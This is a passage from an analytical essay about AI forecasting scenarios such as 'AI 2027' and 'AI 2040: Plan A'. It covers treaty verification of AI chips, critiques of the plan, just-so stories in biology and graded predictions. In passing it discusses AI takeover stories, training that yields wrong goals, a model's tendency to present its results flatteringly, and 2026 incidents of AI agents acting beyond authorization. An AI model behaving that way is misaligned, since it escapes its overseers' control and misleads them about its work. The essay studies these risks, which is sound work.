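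*What success looks like*, which a group of writers in the effective altruism movement posted in 2022, focuses more on politics. It briefly describes several ways AI development might go well. In one, alignment turns out to be much easier than people expected, which assumes what an optimist has to explain.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked in *Success without dignity* (2023) whether a world that handles AI without much skill could still avoid catastrophe. In his story, fairly simple measures make the first human-level systems safe enough, and developers then use those systems to work on the harder problems. Karnofsky acknowledges the story's weak step by attributing the outcome to luck in his subtitle, but readers still have to judge how much luck it requires.

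Two chief executives have written more widely read accounts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) about what powerful AI could do for medicine, poverty and democracy. In June 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI published a short essay listing what he expected from AI in 2025, 2026 and 2027, followed by a wonderful future. Kokotajlo discussed both in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He complained that Amodei gives no dates and assumes that somebody has aligned the AIs. Altman gives dates, but Kokotajlo was disappointed that he wrote so little about how companies will make AI safe and who will control it. His interviewer, Jasmine Sun, had expected to love Amodei's essay but felt less reassured by the end, because Amodei seemed unsure whether AI would be good for democracy.

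Amodei chose to write about benefits, and an essay on what AI could do for medicine doesn't need a theory of alignment. But readers can't treat it as evidence that AI development will go well, because everything it describes happens after alignment has been solved.

Kokotajlo asked optimists to write something with at least a tenth of the detail of *AI 2027*, explaining who decides the AIs' values and how. He would especially like to hear from people at AI companies. He said many of them expect something like his scenario but are too busy building AI to write about it. In one optimistic entry in his team's scenario contest, the Pope gives a speech and the world then moves to global governance. Kokotajlo took off points for plausibility, although he noted that Vice President Vance had said he wanted the Pope to be more involved in AI.

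After finishing the first ending of *AI 2027*, in which AI kills almost everyone, Kokotajlo's team wrote another branch from roughly the same premises to also show a more hopeful outcome. In this branch, the committee votes to slow down, and the company retrains its AI so that people can understand its reasoning. Kokotajlo thought this was, ironically, the most detailed positive vision of AI that anyone had published. But the retraining works within months, though he thinks a few months probably wouldn't be enough. The branch also answers his question about who controls the AI by putting a small group of people in charge of the aligned systems, an outcome few readers would choose.

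### What Plan A proposes

In 2025, Kokotajlo told Sun that his team was working on another branch of *AI 2027* that would show what people should do. It grew into a separate work, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which has more than a dozen supplements. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but doesn't expect governments to adopt it. The rest of the scenario is meant to predict what would happen if they did.

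In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before AI would have taken over all of the work of AI research. Kokotajlo summarised its principles for Rodriguez:

- **Buy time.** AI gets better every year, but nobody lets it improve itself at full speed.
- **Make research public.** Companies publish how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
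- **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group controls the only advanced systems.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal fails, governments destroy the data centres built since it began.

The last principle deals with a problem that the others create, which is that computing power keeps growing during the deal. If the two countries started racing again after several years, they might have ten or a hundred times as many resources as before. The project proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

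Under the plan, companies have built AIs that match top human experts by the mid-2030s, and governments hold development at that level. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government shares the proceeds through a payment to every citizen, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The most capable systems stay in secure, closely monitored data centres while people and AIs work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after the scenario's authors judge that alignment might plausibly be solved.

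According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the underlying view is that people can't stop superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The project also sketches other plans, including Plan S, a much longer halt to AI development.

### The hidden chips

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten explains how the authors deal with this:

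1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each chip from the factory to a licensed customer.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are very hard to hide. Investigators trace the rest through the sales records of chip companies.
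3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors can install monitoring equipment.

This would locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. China would need more than a decade to turn the hidden 1.5% into a decisive advantage, according to the same analysis.

A made-up example shows why such a small remainder sets a time limit. Suppose a country would need two months to gain a decisive advantage using all its chips. With 1.5% of the chips, the same work would take 2 ÷ 0.015, or about 133 months, a little over eleven years. If the inspectors had missed 3%, it would take about five and a half years. An algorithm that halved the computing required would also halve the time. The delay therefore can't last until everybody feels ready, because the hidden project eventually becomes dangerous, and people need to have got what they wanted from the delay before then.

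Licensed computing grows during the deal, and if it doubled every year, the hidden chips would fall from 1.5% of the total to about 0.05% after five years. Kokotajlo argues that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the public ones. But a project far behind the leaders can still build something dangerous, and the hidden project can read all the research that the deal requires companies to publish.

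The 98.5% estimate therefore matters a good deal, and there are grounds for doubting it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, traces routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably still reach China despite years of American export controls, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Sales records don't show where a chip ends up if the buyer quietly passes it on. But Kondi found these routes using trade data, company records and Chinese government records, without any right to inspect a building. Inspectors working under a treaty would have more evidence, if the governments really let them in.

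Besides the hidden chips, the deadline is there because the authors think the deal itself would eventually break down. Astral Codex Ten compares it with the American-Russian nuclear treaties, which lasted a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last one expired in 2026, and with the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also let people train dangerous systems on less and less equipment, until someone could cheat using a few scattered computers.

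### A treaty that nobody could check

In an early draft of the story, the two countries signed their pause before AI became better than the best human programmers, but much of the technology for verifying the pause didn't exist yet. Each government would have had to trust the other or assume that it was cheating, and the authors had already ruled out trust.

The AI Futures Project went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The group says that writing out the plan changed its current policy priorities as well as the scenario.

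Someone who writes a scenario with a treaty dated 2029 has to work out when preparations for verification must start, a question that someone who supports a treaty in general terms can leave to the negotiators. Astral Codex Ten estimates that getting the monitoring technology ready would take one to two years, so the work has to begin by 2028 at the latest, before the president in the story has decided anything. Kokotajlo now urges people with hardware skills to build verification devices. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and thinks it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

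Some people who aren't committed to Plan A have a similar priority. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want the government to speed up verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements later. Developing this technology therefore seems worthwhile even if nobody signs the treaty in the scenario.

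The episode is good evidence that writing a scenario can expose a gap, but it is less clear that a scenario was needed to find this one. Arms-control negotiators have argued about inspections for decades, and one of them might have raised the problem quickly. The account also comes from the people who promote the method.

Writing a crash programme into a story is also much easier than running one. The programme succeeds on schedule because the writers need it to. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* lists seven possible points of failure, including verification research proving harder than expected. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the project's own assessment rates core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He adds that in the scenario, the world goes from early prototypes to a nearly complete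 count of its AI chips in about three years.

### Whether the politics is assumed

Plan A portrays only the American government as unusually wise. Kokotajlo said on a Lawfare podcast that this is deliberately a bit optimistic, and that the scenario assumes the government does what his team recommends.

The project is advising the American government, so it has to be able to describe what would happen if the government followed its advice, even though a historian applying the minimal-rewrite rule might object to so large a change. Assuming equal cooperation from China would spoil the test, since any treaty works if everybody wants it to.

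Critics doubt that the authors can limit the assumption in this way. Reed Albergotti, in Semafor's *View*, thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside greed and personal interest. Friedman, in a more detailed critique, accepts that the authors are candid about the odds. They individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening and, by his account, estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. But he argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on.

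Part of this complaint concerns what a president can do. In the scenario, an alarmed president compels companies, reorganises data centres and commits the country to a decade-long agreement. But Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. The scenario therefore assumes that the government has the legal power to follow the advice as well as the will to do so. Later presidents would also have to keep to the plan. Americans vote for a president in 2032 and 2036, between the deal in 2029 and superintelligence in 2040, and either winner could abandon it. A 48% chance of failure over ten years works out to a bit over 6% a year.

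Friedman also thinks the bargain itself may be impossible. The plan attracts China by giving its companies access to research and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If America kept a decisive lead, Beijing would probably see the deal as containment. Monitoring equipment can detect violations, but it can't make the terms acceptable to both sides.

Kokotajlo's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons partly answers this. A country's warheads are very unlikely to turn on it, but he thinks its AIs more likely than not would under current conditions. He also worries that a president could use superintelligence to end American democracy. If American leaders believed this, they would lose less by giving up the lead than Friedman supposes. The deal would then resemble the alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials on both sides worked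 together constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project.

So the disagreement depends heavily on whether leaders come to share the authors' fears. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics, and argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control. A good test would be to give the Chinese government in the story the same information as the American one, but the priorities Friedman describes, and see whether it signs.

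A reader of the project's blog found a possible contradiction in how Plan A describes the US government. The reader doubted that a government that believed superintelligence was coming and was extremely dangerous would leave AI in private hands, as it does in Plan A. A government that didn't believe this would have no reason to make the deal. The AI Futures Project could answer that governments already let private companies run dangerous industries under close supervision, such as nuclear power in the United States. But the reader also had elections in mind. If voters dislike AI companies, a candidate who promises to take them over has a simpler slogan than one who promises a verification regime.

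In its published replies, the project mostly explains what a scenario is for. It asks critics to compare Plan A with other existing plans rather than with a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices. When Albergotti suggested that optimism might sell better than fear, Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis and that savvier people could turn it into something inspiring. Those are reasonable replies to somebody who expects a forecast, but they don't answer Friedman's point about Congress and the courts, which would affect the plan even under the wisest president.

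### What happens after somebody cheats

Other critics accept the deal and ask how it would work. The plan provides equipment to detect cheating and a way to destroy data centres if the agreement fails, but little between those two steps. The online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the governments have no good way to settle a dispute before they start destroying each other's investments, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, John Jerome noticed a related problem, that the people in charge can explain away evidence of danger when it appears.

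Some of the infrastructure may make a crisis worse. According to Friedman, the scenario puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia so that each side can easily destroy the other's. He argues that nuclear submarines can survive a first strike, but these data centres are vulnerable enough that a government could be tempted to seize or wreck them during a false alarm.

People who share the project's fears disagree about its decision to publish research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that controlling large data centres won't save anyone if researchers publish an algorithm that can produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what researchers may share, as governments do with nuclear secrets. One of the scenario's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to tougher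 measures if there were political will and a way to limit the downsides. Another participant pointed out that if only Chinese and American officials knew of such an algorithm, each government could run it secretly, which would undermine the deal.

The dispute depends on how much algorithmic progress still requires many chips. Another commenter estimated about 90%, without explaining the figure. If that is roughly right, controlling chips addresses most of the danger, but if it is much too high, inspectors learn little from counting hidden chips.

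Another variant, Plan A*, would heavily restrict the supply of chips and put less effort into slowing algorithmic progress. Its proposer thinks it would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also leave less computing power for a renewed race if the deal collapsed. Plan A can keep that computing power out of a race only by destroying data centres in time.

Rapid progress may also never come. One Astral Codex Ten reader wanted more discussion of a future in which AI's ability to improve itself stalls or slows down. In that future, the treaty would delay useful technology for little benefit. Scott Alexander concedes in his post that if AI is only on track to produce a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

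### Why a plausible success story isn't enough

A plan needs at least one believable story in which it works. If its supporters repeatedly try to write one and every draft depends on an extremely unlikely event at the same step, they have no good reason to expect the plan to succeed. They might still have missed a way to make it work, but if nobody can describe one, they can hardly ask a government to commit a decade to the plan.

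One success story helps a plan's supporters much less than one failure story helps a critic. Christiano's imagined failures can refute the claim that an alignment method is safe in every case, while a believable version of Plan A shows only that the plan could work under the conditions its authors chose. Those conditions include the year of the deal, the date when the verification equipment is ready, and a president who listens. According to the figure Friedman reports, the deal breaks down or becomes seriously impaired within ten years almost half the time, so readers also need to know what happens in those cases. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

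A story about one plan also can't show that the plan is the best one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% if nobody acts. An ambitious treaty would cut it to 15% but has a 10% chance of adoption. A modest domestic law would cut it only to 35% but has a 60% chance of adoption. The treaty reduces the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points and the law by 3, even though the risk falls much further if the treaty is adopted than if the law is. The law's advantage would grow if passing it made the treaty more likely.

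Kokotajlo now prefers a similar order of events. Rodriguez and Cox report that he thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. To the common objection that China would carry on and overtake America, he answers that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. Someone writing that scenario would have to decide how long this would remain true once Chinese companies noticed that the Americans had slowed down.

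## Just-so stories and testing a scenario against evidence

Plan A and the ending of *AI 2027* describe events that haven't happened, so a critic can attack their logic but can't compare them with what occurred. Evolutionary biologists, by contrast, can see the outcome, such as a bird that attacks intruders near its nest, but have to work out which of many possible histories produced it. It is easy to make up a history that fits. Critics call such a history, when nobody has tested it against rival explanations, a just-so story, after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how the camel got its hump and the leopard its spots.

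Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, made this charge against much of their own field. They complained that biologists divided an animal into traits, assumed that natural selection had shaped each one for some use, and stopped once they had thought of a plausible use. If that use turned out to be wrong, they proposed another. For example, biologists once thought that the zig-zag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later decided that they worked as sieves to keep out large particles. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the newer explanation might be right, but objected that after the first one failed, nobody had asked whether the edges had any use at all.

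A dome resting on arches always has spandrels, the tapering spaces between arches that meet beneath it. In St Mark's in Venice, artists filled the four spandrels with mosaics that suit the shape so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for them. Similarly, staff at Boston's Museum of Science wrote on a label that *Tyrannosaurus* might have used its tiny front legs to get up from lying down. Gould and Lewontin didn't doubt that the animal used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, and the shrinking may simply have accompanied the growth of the head and hind legs. Biologists can check that by measuring how body parts grow in proportion to one another.

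### Two bluebird experiments

Their main example is an experiment on mountain bluebirds that David Barash published in 1976. He put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was out foraging. He did this three times at ten-day intervals, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards, and counted the returning male's aggressive approaches to the stuffed bird and to his mate. The first time, the males were very aggressive towards the stuffed bird and somewhat less so towards their mates. Their aggression towards the stuffed bird then declined steadily, and towards their mates it fell almost to zero.

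Barash explained this by natural selection. Before the female lays her eggs, a rival might father the chicks, so a male gains by driving him away and perhaps by replacing a mate who may have been unfaithful. Once she has laid, that risk is gone. The results fit this explanation.

Barash's results also fit a more mundane explanation, that the male remembers the stuffed bird from last time and knows it is a fake. The experiment couldn't distinguish the two explanations, because every male had already seen the model before the eggs were laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested showing a male the model for the first time after the eggs are laid. An attack as fierce as those the other males made before laying would count against Barash's explanation, while little reaction would count against the mundane one.

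Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1978 with eastern bluebirds, hoping to confirm the result. The males never attacked their mates after inspecting the model. Females attacked female models more than males attacked male ones, and one flew off with a model's head. Morton's group then suggested that spare females might be common among mountain bluebirds and scarce among eastern ones, so that an eastern male who drove away his mate would have trouble replacing her. Gould and Lewontin asked "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study".

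A biologist could have tested the new suggestion, though, by counting the unmated females in both populations. If they had been equally scarce, the explanation would have been wrong. Similarly, repairing a broken AI scenario is reasonable if the repair leads to something people can check, but if nobody checks it, the author has only replaced one untested story with another.

### Predictions that can fail

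Gould and Lewontin's paper is still famous, but many evolutionary biologists think others have answered it. Queller (1995) called it an opinion piece and "a rhetorical masterpiece", and wrote that several authors had effectively addressed its arguments. One reply is that a hypothesis about adaptation can make predictions precise enough to be shown wrong.

A well-known case is W. D. Hamilton's 1967 work on sex ratios. In some wasps, one or more mothers lay their eggs in the same place, such as the inside of a fig, and their offspring mate there before the daughters leave. If there is only one mother, her sons compete only with each other, so she should have just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. If there are many mothers, a son can also mate with other mothers' daughters, so extra sons are worth more. Hamilton calculated that with n mothers, the share of sons should be (n − 1) ÷ 2n,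 which is 25% for two mothers, 40% for five and close to 50% for a large number. In the 1980s, Allen Herre studied fig wasps in Panama and found that the share of sons did rise with the number of mothers, although it didn't match the formula exactly. If Hamilton had only called the wasps' sex ratio "adaptive", any result would have fitted his claim.

Biologists also test adaptive explanations by comparing species. If large testes help males whose mates also mate with other males, species whose females commonly mate with several males should have larger testes for their body size. Alexander Harcourt and colleagues found this pattern among primates in 1981. Female chimpanzees mate with many males, while female gorillas usually mate with one. A chimpanzee's testes weigh several times as much as a gorilla's, although the gorilla is much heavier. Related species can share a trait because they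 inherited it from the same ancestor, so biologists need cases where the trait evolved separately.

These examples show that biologists can test stories about adaptation, but not that they usually do. Gould and Lewontin's complaint still applies to anyone who stops at a plausible story.

### Traces of past events

Geologists can't rerun the past, so they have to test their stories against the evidence it left. *Historicity and Explanation* (2019) gives the example of the Hawaiian Islands, which lie in a line with the biggest at the eastern end. On the usual account, the Pacific plate moved across a hot spot in the mantle, which produced one volcano after another, and the youngest island is the biggest because it has had the least time to erode. The islands do get older towards the north-west, as expected. But a crack spreading through the plate could also have produced a line of islands in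 order of age, so the ages alone aren't enough to choose between the two accounts. A column of hot rock rising from deep in the mantle would be evidence for the hot spot, because the crack explanation doesn't require such a column.

The philosopher Carol Cleland argues that historical scientists make progress by looking for traces that favor one explanation over its rivals, which she calls smoking guns. One of her main examples is the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported unusually large amounts of iridium in the thin layer of clay that marks the extinction. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and much more common in asteroids. An exploding star could also have supplied it, but the star should have left a form of plutonium too, and the team found none. Volcanoes could perhaps have supplied the iridium, but they don't easily explain the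 violently shocked quartz grains that geologists later found in the same layer. In the early 1990s geologists identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico.

Cleland is optimistic about this kind of work because an event usually leaves many traces, and investigators need only a few of them to work out what happened. Someone writing about 2030 has no such traces, and many futures are consistent with everything we know about the present. The most a scenario writer can do now is name the observations that would distinguish the scenario from the alternatives.

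Speculation can still help people find evidence. Currie and Sterelny (2017), in *In defence of story-telling*, argue that a speculative link between well-established events can act as a scaffold that makes new evidence relevant. The Chicxulub crater is a good example, though not one of theirs. Geophysicists looking for oil surveyed it in the 1970s, but their survey became relevant to the debate about dinosaurs only after somebody proposed an asteroid impact. Currie and Sterelny also think that stories about the past face stricter limits as knowledge grows, since an author has to do more than avoid contradicting the data. They recommend combining narratives, which can follow a complicated sequence of events, with simple formal models, which are more precise but leave a lot out.

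Philosophers distinguish showing how something could have happened from showing how it did. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger addressed the old doubt that something as complicated as an eye could evolve gradually. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells and changed its shape by 1% at a time, requiring each change to sharpen vision. After 1,829 steps they had an eye with a lens, like a fish's. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they estimated that this would take fewer than 400,000 generations. Their work is a strong reply to the claim that no gradual route exists, but it doesn't show which route our own ancestors took, which biologists need embryos, genes and fossils to work out.

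A scenario written to test an argument describes how something could happen, as do Christiano's failure stories. An author who has found one believable route to takeover makes a mistake if they treat it as the route events will follow.

### The argument from human evolution

Many people who expect misaligned AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, support the first step of the takeover story with an account of human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but people don't particularly want to spread their genes. They want things like sex, sweet food and company, which tended to lead to surviving children in our ancestors' conditions. Then conditions changed, people invented contraception, and birth rates fell. Developers train an AI by rewarding certain behaviour, so a capable AI may likewise end up wanting something that accompanied the reward during training.

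The comparison with evolution is quite good as an account of what could happen, because it gives one real case in which a process that selected for one thing produced capable minds that want something else. Using it to predict what AI training will do also requires showing that evolution and training are alike in the ways that matter, and there are at least two reasons to doubt that they are. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so selection could hardly have given them a desire to spread genes, while a language model has read a great deal about what people want from it. The AI researcher Quintin Pope has also argued that evolution shaped the genome, which builds a brain that then learns for itself, whereas training changes an AI's network directly. He thinks the way people acquire values during their lives is a better comparison.

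Both sides accept the facts about people but disagree about AI, so only evidence from AI can settle this.

The argument can also turn into a just-so story. A believer counts an AI's misbehavior as support, and can explain its good behavior by saying that its circumstances haven't changed enough yet or that it is hiding its aims. Either explanation might be true, but someone who always has one ready should say in advance what result would count against the argument.

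Researchers could use an experiment much like the one Gould and Lewontin wanted for bluebirds. They would train a system in conditions where the intended goal and some substitute always go together, then separate the two and see which one the system pursues. Lauro Langosco and colleagues did this with a simple video game in which the coin always lay at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the trained agents often ran past it to the end. This shows that training can produce the wrong goal, at least in a small system that doesn't understand what its makers want. The argument from evolution would look much weaker if larger models, trained the way companies train their products, usually kept to the intended goal after researchers separated the two, and did so more reliably as they got better at understanding people's intentions. The argument would look stronger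 if they kept to it less reliably as they became more capable.

*AI 2027* contains a more specific story about where an AI's goals come from. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), training gives a model "drives". For example, understanding a task makes success more likely, so the model acquires a drive to understand its tasks. It may also acquire a drive towards self-presentation, a tendency to show its results in the best possible light.

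This explanation takes one trait at a time and gives each a use, which is the habit that Gould and Lewontin criticised. Self-presentation might instead be a by-product of learning to write by imitating people, who boast about their work. If so, the model should already boast before the training that supposedly produced the tendency, and researchers can check by testing it before and after. They could also train two copies, rewarding one for results that look good and the other for admitting failure. If both boasted equally afterwards, the explanation would be wrong for that trait.

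A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* thought the scenario's claims about alignment were essentially unfalsifiable for now, because "we can't grade 'the model was aligned' until something goes properly wrong". This objection applies to a bare statement that a model is aligned, but less to a claim about how a particular drive arises.

### The 2021 story after four years

Parts of two scenarios can now be checked against events. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader of Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* picked out 35 statements from its entries for 2022, 2023 and 2024 that could count as predictions. The reader scored each one from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 meant the fact was already generally known and 5 meant there was no trend to go by.

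| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The post gives the last two totals as 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The share of predictions that were fully right falls from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year builds on the one before. All the clear misses had a difficulty of at least 3. One was the prediction that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because the industry had built many new factories. The reader thought the technical predictions had generally done better than those about society.

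That is a good record for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT, but the grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Some predictions were vague, such as "the hype is building". The reader changed several scores after Lifland saw them, though Lifland didn't endorse them all. The reader also had a language model grade the predictions for 2022 and 2023 without web access. Its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

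Kokotajlo reviewed the story himself in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk. Collier found the story "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had expected AI systems to write notes to themselves before answering, and then to work in groups that check each other's output, and both happened roughly when he guessed. He overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories and underestimated how many people would use chatbots. He also expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, and admitted he should have roughly estimated what this would cost.

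Kokotajlo's largest miss was propaganda. In his story, governments and parties use AI to persuade people so effectively that by 2026 liberals and conservatives use separate versions of the internet. He said he had basically got this wrong, but that the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone knowing, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. A reader of the interview argued that the prediction had come true at a deeper level, through flattering chatbots and recommendation systems that influence what people see. Gould and Lewontin described the same move in biology, where researchers replace a failed explanation with another of the same kind. Kokotajlo still concluded that he was probably just wrong, though he was uncertain.

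Collier asked how much this record should make her trust *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The 2021 story looked further ahead in years, but *AI 2027* has to get more technological changes right, including AI that improves itself. People also remember the 2021 story because it did well, so working out how much to trust detailed AI stories in general would require grading the forgotten ones too.

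### Sixty-five per cent of the predicted pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027*. For each quantity, they estimated how fast reality was moving as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. Their combined estimate was about 65%. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85%. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the rise was less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario predicted that companies would reach that value in June.

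The 65% also depends on several choices by the graders. They averaged the results within each category and then combined the categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they didn't want those to dominate. A simple average of all 15 would have been 75%. The length of coding task that an AI can complete was either slightly ahead of schedule or at 66% of the predicted pace. The lower figure comes from a comparison with the team's originally published graph, which contained an error. The score for how much AI speeds up research was very low, and one of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had changed its mind about how large the speed-up was to begin with, and less about how fast it was growing.

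One of the misses supports Harms's objection to the size of the leading company's lead over its American rivals in the scenario. That lead was three to nine months, while the graders estimated the real one at zero to two months.

The team graded the scenario again in August 2026. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Progress may have sped up, but the graders had also removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had done badly, so the new figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. They thought the scenario's account of early 2026, when AI takes over much of the coding, was very good. Mid-2026 was more of a miss, they thought, because as far as they could tell China hadn't merged its AI projects or made acquiring chips a national priority. The scenario's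 biggest error was about how much attention the public pays to AI. The graders wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than the survey showed. They may be right, but changing the measure after a miss can make a scenario look more accurate than it was.

The scenario also has the leading company secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by now. The graders doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was this secure, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses the 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted on outside systems without authorization. These incidents make it easier to believe the step in takeover stories where an AI gets past its developers' limits, but they are much weaker evidence for the steps about lasting goals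 and lasting control.

So far the grades cover the least disputed part of the scenario. A critic who thinks that AI will never take over could accept every prediction for 2025. Grades of other forecasts have the same limit. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* reviews a long 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner. It marks one claim as wrong, that secret algorithms would give America a durable lead, and leaves his claims about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence pending.

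*AI 2027* describes a detailed trajectory, which its team later grades against events to adjust its forecasts. If events are roughly on track rather than going in a different direction, the team moves the dates to match the actual speed. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60% it would do so in early 2028. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that three other methods gave similar dates. The team noted that it might have been subconsciously biased when it chose the inputs to its model, although its members tried not to look at the results first.

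Changing the dates is reasonable if events are following the scenario's path more slowly. But the team hasn't said what observation would show that events are following a different path, so almost any missed prediction can count as a delay. The team could still set such a test for the next step. In the scenario, research speeds up several-fold within months once AI has automated coding. If companies fully automate coding and their research is hardly any faster a year later, the mechanism behind the takeoff is wrong, and changing the dates won't fix it.

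## What experiments show about detail and judgement

Nobody can grade the later parts of *AI 2027* yet, so its writers and readers can only go by how plausible each step seems to them. In some psychology experiments, people who spelled something out became less sure that they understood it, and in others they came to think an event more likely. None of these experiments tested people who write AI scenarios.

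### Explaining how a zip works

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people understand everyday things. A later paper on the same effect, *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a can opener or a zip. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, and afterwards rated their understanding lower than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their first experiment had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but other researchers have since found the same effect in experts and in children.

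Participants overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. A scenario has both a plot and mechanisms. An author can know a takeover story well enough to retell it from beginning to end without noticing that they have no idea how the AI came to control the power stations. They would have to try to explain that step to find out.

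People also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how its parts make it work, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how radio waves carry the sound. Similarly, a person who has often argued that "the government would step in" can easily mistake knowing how to use that phrase in a debate for knowing which official would do what.

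### Explaining a policy

If people lose confidence in their understanding, they might also hold their opinions less strongly. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues tested this in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), using American policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants gave their position and rated their understanding, then explained in detail how the policy would work. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. People who instead listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate. In a third experiment, participants who had explained how the policy would work were less willing to donate to a group campaigning on the issue.

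This result hasn't held up, though it would have strongly supported writing scenarios, since a scenario has to supply mechanisms while an abstract argument mostly lists reasons. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records two failed attempts to repeat the work. In the first, from 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the second experiment with 306 people and again with 405, and the third with 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. Their participants did report understanding the policies less well after explaining them, which fits the original illusion. Sloman (2022), a member of the original team, notes that this part of the finding has replicated several times.

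Giving reasons also seems to do little. PoliSciData's *Why Asking Voters to Explain Their Views Doesn't Change Much* describes an experiment by Jack Blumenau on the old idea that having to justify political views makes them more coherent and less polarised.

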